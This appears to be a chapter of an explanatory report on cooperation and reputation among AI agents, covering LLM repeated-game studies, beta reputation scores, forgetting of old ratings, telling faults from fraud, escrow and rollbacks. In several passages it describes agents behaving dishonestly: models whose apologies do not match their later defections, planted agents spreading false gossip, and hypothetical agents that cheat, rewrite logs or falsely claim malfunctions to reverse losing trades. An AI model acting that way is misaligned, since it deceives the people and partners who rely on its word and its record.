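In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the past a model should see. Seven open-weight models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against copies of themselves. After each round, the game had a 99 per cent chance of continuing, up to 500 rounds. The models could see between 0 and 80 previous rounds.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models were given more of the game's history. In the other ten, it stayed at 95 per cent or above. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when given the last two rounds, but in 21 per cent when given the last 80. Most models defected when given no history.

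Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection triggers retaliation, and that both remain for many rounds in the text the model reads. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, which reacts only to the latest move, a model with a long history keeps reading about all the earlier defections and retaliations. In one test, the researchers replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so the history's content mattered, not just its length. Cooperation often fell less when the models did not have to reason step by step before choosing.

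In another test, the researchers trained one small model on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With the longest history, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. However, 98 per cent of the examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

An owner could show its agent only the last few rounds with each partner. But a partner could then cheat, behave well until the cheating dropped out of view, and cheat again.

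The model can also write its whole strategy in advance. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which researchers turned such strategies into programs. Claude was markedly sensitive to noise in that benchmark. But an owner can detect this sensitivity before using the strategy by running the program with simulated errors.

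Changing the model directly seems less predictable. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) altered a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to make it more forgiving. Another model rated its answers as more forgiving in every game. But in some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pushing the activations the opposite way also raised the ratings.

### Apologies and compensation

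Agents that use language can also apologize and explain what went wrong, which might prevent the feuds that contrite tit for tat leaves unresolved. But an apology requires no sacrifice, so a cheat can offer one too.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 between August and October 2026. In each of 8,640 games, the researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. After seeing the other's decision, it chose whether to cooperate or defect.

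In 480 of the games, an agent that apologised could also take over part of its partner's penalty. For example, if an agent had defected alone and had a penalty of 0 while its partner had 10, it could take over 5 to make their penalties equal.

The agents' apologies did not reliably predict what they did next. Claude apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral apologised after its partner had exploited it, but then kept defecting even when its partner cooperated. When one side had defected and an apology came with compensation, two copies of GPT-5.5 or two copies of Gemini went on to cooperate, but compensated apologies from Claude and Mistral did not lead to mutual cooperation.

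These games differ from a real dispute in several ways. The models only read about the earlier round, and each game ended after one more choice, so there was no long relationship to save. The compensation changed the penalties the agents saw but didn't affect any later payoff. Each pair was two copies of one model, so the results don't show how GPT-5.5 would respond to an apology from Mistral. The results do suggest that the publisher's agent should judge the translation agent by its next chapter rather than its apology.

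### Gossip among language models

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can sustain indirect reciprocity by talking about each other. In their main game, one agent could pay a cost to give another a larger benefit, and no two agents met twice. The agents were told to maximise their own long-term earnings. In some runs, the recipient then told the whole group how the donor had behaved, in one of five tones from praise to severe criticism.

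Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. Without gossip, six never gave anything, GPT-4o mini gave 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Each average comes from five runs, so some are imprecise. Qwen3's 69 per cent, for example, has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

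The reasoning models responded to the incentives much as the theory predicts. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to give even with gossip, since nobody could reward them after that round. They also cooperated more when later payoffs counted for more.

Earlier experiments made cooperation easier in other ways. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, started each agent with 10 units and doubled whatever a donor gave. Donors saw information about the recipient's reputation, and the top-scoring half of the agents survived into the next generation. Zhu and colleagues object that a central system supplied this information, and that selfish players had no reason to give because the game had a fixed end. They also point out that the 2025 version of Ren and colleagues' reputation study included some altruistic agents from the start.

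Replacing the gossip with a 1 or 0 made cooperation drop sharply unless the agents had agreed that 1 meant good. Even with that agreement, several models did worse than they had with gossip. ERC-8004's reviewers have a similar problem when they use the same label for scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. A written comment is less ambiguous, but another agent has to interpret it.

Zhu and colleagues also added two dishonest agents that never gave, praised each other and spread false complaints about the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience. An open system would be a harder test because dishonest agents there could change their names or add identifiers, which these two could not do. Two dishonest agents are also much easier to discount than the 80 wallets that one operator funded on Base.

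## Repairing an agent's record after an honest mistake

Partners can use their own memory of past dealings to decide whether to forgive a mistake, but a stranger sees only an agent's public record. Whether an honest agent gets its next job may therefore depend on how the scoring formula treats a single failure.

### What one failure costs

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, took such a formula from statistics. Customers don't know how often an agent really succeeds, so they start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Each completed job then makes some rates more plausible and others less. The resulting curve is a beta distribution, and its average serves as the agent's score. After s successes and f failures, the score is

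(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

A newcomer therefore scores 0.50, and an agent with 20 successes scores 21/22, or 0.955. One failure lowers that agent's score to 21/23, or 0.913, and it then needs 21 successes in a row to get back to 0.955. It has no reason to change its name, because its score would then drop to 0.50.

By contrast, an agent whose first jobs go badly can gain by taking a new name. With one success and two failures it scores 0.40, less than a newcomer. The same is true of any agent with more failures than successes, including some good ones. An agent that gets nine jobs in ten right still has a one-in-ten chance of failing its first, which would leave it with a score of 0.33. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, a bad record can't leave an agent worse off than a newcomer by more than the price of a new name.

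A marketplace can reduce the temptation to start over under a new name by giving newcomers a lower score. Suppose it uses (s + 1)/(s + f + 5), as if every agent had begun with one success and four failures. A newcomer then scores 0.20, while the agent with one success and two failures scores 0.25 and keeps its name. But an agent that makes no mistakes now needs 35 jobs to reach 0.90, instead of 8, and any agent with more than four failures per success would still raise its score by starting over. Only a starting score of zero would remove the temptation completely, and customers who went by the score would then never hire a newcomer.

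Jøsang and Ismail also let ratings of valuable jobs count for more, so that an agent can't build a large reputation on trivial deals. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other.

However, this weighting can be hard on an honest agent. If a rating counts once for every $10, an agent that does 20 good $10 jobs and then botches an $800 one scores 21/102, or 0.21. That seems right for a fraud, but an honest agent that made one expensive mistake would get the same score, and it too would do better under a new name.

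In a further refinement, a rating counts for less if the rater has a weak reputation. A complaint from someone with five good ratings and no bad ones counts as five eighths of a complaint, and one from a rater with no record counts for nothing. This makes complaints from new Sybils harmless, but it also lets a dishonest agent cheat new customers without damaging its score. Jøsang and Ismail assumed that some other mechanism stops agents from changing identity.

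### Letting old failures fade

Because an agent's behaviour may change, Jøsang and Ismail propose multiplying all its earlier ratings by a forgetting factor each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a failure counts as 0.9 of a failure after the next job, 0.81 after two jobs, and less than 0.1 after 22.

Successes fade in the same way. The history of an agent that has never failed counts for at most ten successes (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), so its score can't rise above 11/12, or 0.917. If an agent at that maximum fails once, its score drops to 0.833 and then climbs to 0.908 over the next 22 good jobs.

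Forgetting also stops an agent from relying on old successes. Suppose customers hire any agent with a score of at least 0.80. If old results never fade, an agent with 500 successes can fail 124 times in a row before it drops below that level. With a factor of 0.9, a second failure in a row lowers even an agent with a perfect record to 0.758. This faster drop would help customers of the translation agent whose owner switched to a cheaper model overnight.

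The drawback is that a cheat can wait for its offence to fade and then cheat again, as it could with a partner that remembers only the last few rounds. With a factor of 0.9, an agent can cheat on every twelfth job indefinitely without its score falling below 0.80. A plain average would allow even more cheating, nearly one job in five, but customers with the full history could check the individual jobs. If an agent cheated on every twelfth job, they would see 40 evenly spaced frauds after 480 jobs, whereas the faded record would contain the equivalent of about 1.4 failures.

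With this method, the agent must at least do honest work while it waits. If ratings faded with time instead, it could stay idle, and an honest agent that got little work would lose its good record.

### How much to forget

A marketplace can also show the average of an agent's last few ratings and drop the rest. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari look at how many recent ratings to average so that honesty is the best strategy for the widest range of sellers.

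A longer window isn't always a stronger deterrent. Suppose the price of a $10 translation moves in proportion to the agent's average rating. In a window of ten ratings, one bad rating costs the agent $1 on each of the next ten jobs. In a window of 100, it costs 10 cents on each of the next 100. Both add up to $10, but an agent that plans to leave after 20 jobs loses only $2 under the long window, less than the $8 it gains from a careless translation. But ten ratings are a poor measure of skill, since an agent that fails one job in 20 has a 60 per cent chance of showing ten perfect ratings.

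Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, model a market in which new customers see only the last few periods of a seller's conduct. Customers gradually come to trust the seller even though they know it is an opportunist. Dealing with the seller is reasonable while it has more to gain by building up its record, and later customers bear the loss. Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, describe the resulting cycle, in which the seller makes an effort until its reputation reaches the maximum, exploits it, and starts again. If the past fades too quickly, the period of good behaviour may never occur, and *Essays on reputation and repeated games* finds that beyond a certain speed of fading, the long-lived player always acts for immediate gain.

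Elul and Gottardi make a case for erasing failures. In their model, entrepreneurs borrow for a new project in every period. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed, while risky ones can fail even if they work hard. Lenders can't tell the two types apart until an entrepreneur defaults. They then know that the entrepreneur is risky, and nobody lends to that entrepreneur again.

Erasing a default puts the borrower back among those with clean records. Borrowers then have less reason to fear defaulting. But a borrower whose default is erased gets credit again at a lower interest rate and has a clean record to protect, and both are reasons to work hard. Elul and Gottardi find that erasing some defaults can raise total welfare, mainly if effort isn't too burdensome and there aren't too many risky borrowers, but that erasing all of them is best only in extreme cases.

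Erasing a default can help only if agents sometimes fail despite working hard. If hard work always succeeded, every default would result from misbehaviour.

Elul and Gottardi report that 113 countries had credit bureaus in January 2007, and that more than 90 per cent of those countries limited how long a bureau could report bad news. In the United States, a personal bankruptcy is removed from the file after at most ten years. A study by Musto, which they cite, found that credit scores rose by 19 per cent and card limits by $1,800 after the removal. But these borrowers later defaulted more often than others with similar scores, so the erased information would still have been useful to lenders.

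No lender would choose to ignore a borrower's past defaults, so Elul and Gottardi conclude that a regulator has to impose forgetting. This would be difficult with a public register like ERC-8004, where even a revoked rating stays visible. A marketplace could leave old failures out of its own score, but any buyer could still look them up in the register and count them.

*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what to erase. In its model, sellers change between good and bad at random times, much as an agent might when its owner replaces the model. If average quality is low, permanent records eventually destroy the market. Suppose a good translation is worth $15 to a customer and costs $8 to make, a bad one is worth nothing, and half of all agents are good. Once an agent has a bad record, the chance that it has become good again rises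 towards one half but never above it. Customers will therefore pay it at most $7.50, which is less than the cost of a good translation, so it never works again. In time, every good agent turns bad at least once and is shut out in the same way.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's remedy is to keep bad records for a long time and good ones only briefly, if at all. Suppose 50 of 100 agents are good and 50 are bad, and the marketplace shows bad records for 20 of the bad ones. Of the 80 agents without a record, 50 are good, so customers will pay up to $9.38 to try one. If the marketplace also shows good records for 30 of the good agents, only 20 of the 50 agents still without a record are good. Customers will then pay only up to $6 for one, and nobody tries them.

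The two models differ partly because Elul and Gottardi's borrowers never change type. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that keeping successes while forgetting defaults would make the market in their model collapse when average quality is low. Their remedy has a weakness in open systems where names are free, because agents with bad records can take new names and join the agents without records. Customers will then again pay no more than the average agent is worth.

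It makes sense to treat an AI agent's faults and frauds differently. A fault in one version of the software becomes irrelevant once the owner replaces that version, so the failures it caused can soon stop counting against the agent. A fraud is evidence about the owner, who stays the same when the software changes, so it should count for much longer. A marketplace can apply this rule only if it can distinguish faults from frauds.

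### Telling an error from a fraud

A customer who receives a useless translation can't see whether the model made an unlucky mistake or the owner skipped the checks to save money. A log of what the agent read and did may show where the job went wrong, but the owner usually keeps the log and can rewrite it after a complaint. Rewriting is harder if the agent has to send a hash of each entry to an outside party as it works, though the owner could still log invented entries from the start. Even a genuine log doesn't show why the owner chose a cheap model.

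An agent's explanation for a failure is more credible if outsiders can confirm it. Suppose a model provider has an outage, and forty agents that depend on it miss their deadlines in the same hour. All forty have a credible excuse, although a cheat could wait for an outage and deliver its worst work then. "The model misread the file" is a much weaker excuse because it fits almost any failure. The customer could send the same file again to see whether the agent repeats the mistake, but the agent's owner may have prepared for that.

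Repeated failures are harder to explain as accidents. An agent that accidentally fails an average of one job in 100 has only about a 1 in 290 chance of failing five or more out of 100, if its failures are independent. But a single faulty update can spoil a whole week's work, so it helps to look at which jobs failed as well as how many. If an agent fails three jobs out of 100 at random, the chance that all three are among the ten most expensive is about 1 in 1,350. Such a pattern doesn't prove cheating, because expensive jobs may also be more difficult, though a cheat can avoid it only by giving up some of its most profitable frauds or by using a new name for each.

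An offer of compensation is good evidence of honesty only if it costs a cheat more than an honest agent, and a plain refund may not cost the cheat enough to remove the advantage of cheating. Suppose an agent charges $10 per translation and customers discover half of all careless ones. If the agent produces careless translations at almost no cost and gives a refund whenever someone complains, it still keeps an average of about $5 a job, compared with $2 for careful work. Having to pay back $16 each time would reduce its average to about $2. An honest agent that fails one job in 100 would pay at most 16 cents a job on average, so it could easily promise the $16 in advance.

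A customer who gets $16 back on a $10 job has a reason to complain about good work, so the extra $6 should go to somebody else. Elul and Gottardi discuss a related arrangement, in which a borrower later repays a defaulted debt and the lender agrees not to report the default. They expect this to provide some of the benefits of forgetting, but only for borrowers who can afford to repay, and it might weaken their incentives. It also resembles eBay's mutual withdrawal of ratings, which sellers could use as a bargaining tool.

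The Beta system allows a compromise, because a customer can split one rating between success and failure. If a failure followed by a full refund counts as half of each, the score of the agent with 20 successes falls to 0.935 instead of 0.913. Counting the job as a complete success would let an agent that pays only when caught keep a perfect record.

### Making good the loss

Repairing the record doesn't return the customer's money. The usual safeguard is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the work. Some agents on the Base blockchain already receive payments this way. Escrow prevents the seller from disappearing with the money, but someone still has to decide who gets it if the buyer doesn't respond. If the money goes to the seller at the deadline, careless sellers profit from inattentive buyers. If it goes back to the buyer, dishonest buyers can keep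 the translation without paying.

Staged payment limits the loss without requiring a judge. If the publisher pays $1 for each of ten chapters and checks each one before ordering the next, neither side can lose much more than one chapter's worth of money or work. This suits long translations better than jobs whose parts are useless on their own.

Once money has left escrow, how easily a buyer can recover it depends on the payment method. Buyers who pay by card can dispute a charge through their bank, which can take the money back from the seller. A completed blockchain payment is normally final, so the buyer has to rely on the recipient to return the money.

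*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes extending reversal beyond payments through "rollbacks", tools that would void or undo an agent's actions. For example, a bank might hold an agent's large transfers for a day so that the principal could cancel them. A company might keep the previous version of every file an agent edits, or a shop might let an agent cancel an order until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

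Rollbacks would work well for actions that stay inside one system, such as deleting a file or placing an order that hasn't shipped. They can't make a competitor forget a manuscript that an agent emailed to it by mistake, or undo the work of a mechanic who has followed a faulty manual. A rollback can also move a loss instead of removing it. If the translation agent has already paid another agent to check the Finnish text, refunding the publisher's $10 leaves the translation agent to bear the cost of the check.

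A right to reverse transactions also invites abuse. A trading agent could buy shares, wait a day, and claim a malfunction whenever the price had fallen. Its owner would keep the gains and pass the losses to whoever sold the shares. Systems that allow rollbacks therefore need either short deadlines and a fee for each rollback, or someone who can check whether the agent really malfunctioned.

The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol of 2026 addresses disputes over agents' dealings. In arbitration, both sides agree to accept a neutral person's decision instead of going to court. Arbitrators would need to know what the agents agreed to and whom they acted for. Signed mandates like the editor's $15 limit could supply part of that evidence.

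Small disputes are the hardest to handle this way. Jøsang and Ismail noted in 2002 that legal procedures often cost more than the contract is worth, and most agent payments are far smaller than online purchases were then. If reviewing a complaint costs $50, nobody will review every complaint about a $10 translation.

A marketplace could instead review one complaint in 20, chosen at random, at an average cost of $2.50 per complaint. If sellers keep the money unless a review goes against them, a careless seller gains $8 a job and faces a one-in-20 chance of a penalty. The penalty has to be at least $160 to cancel that gain, even if every careless job leads to a complaint. A seller without a known company behind it might be unable to pay, so the marketplace would need a deposit of the same size, equal to an honest translation agent's profit on 80 jobs.
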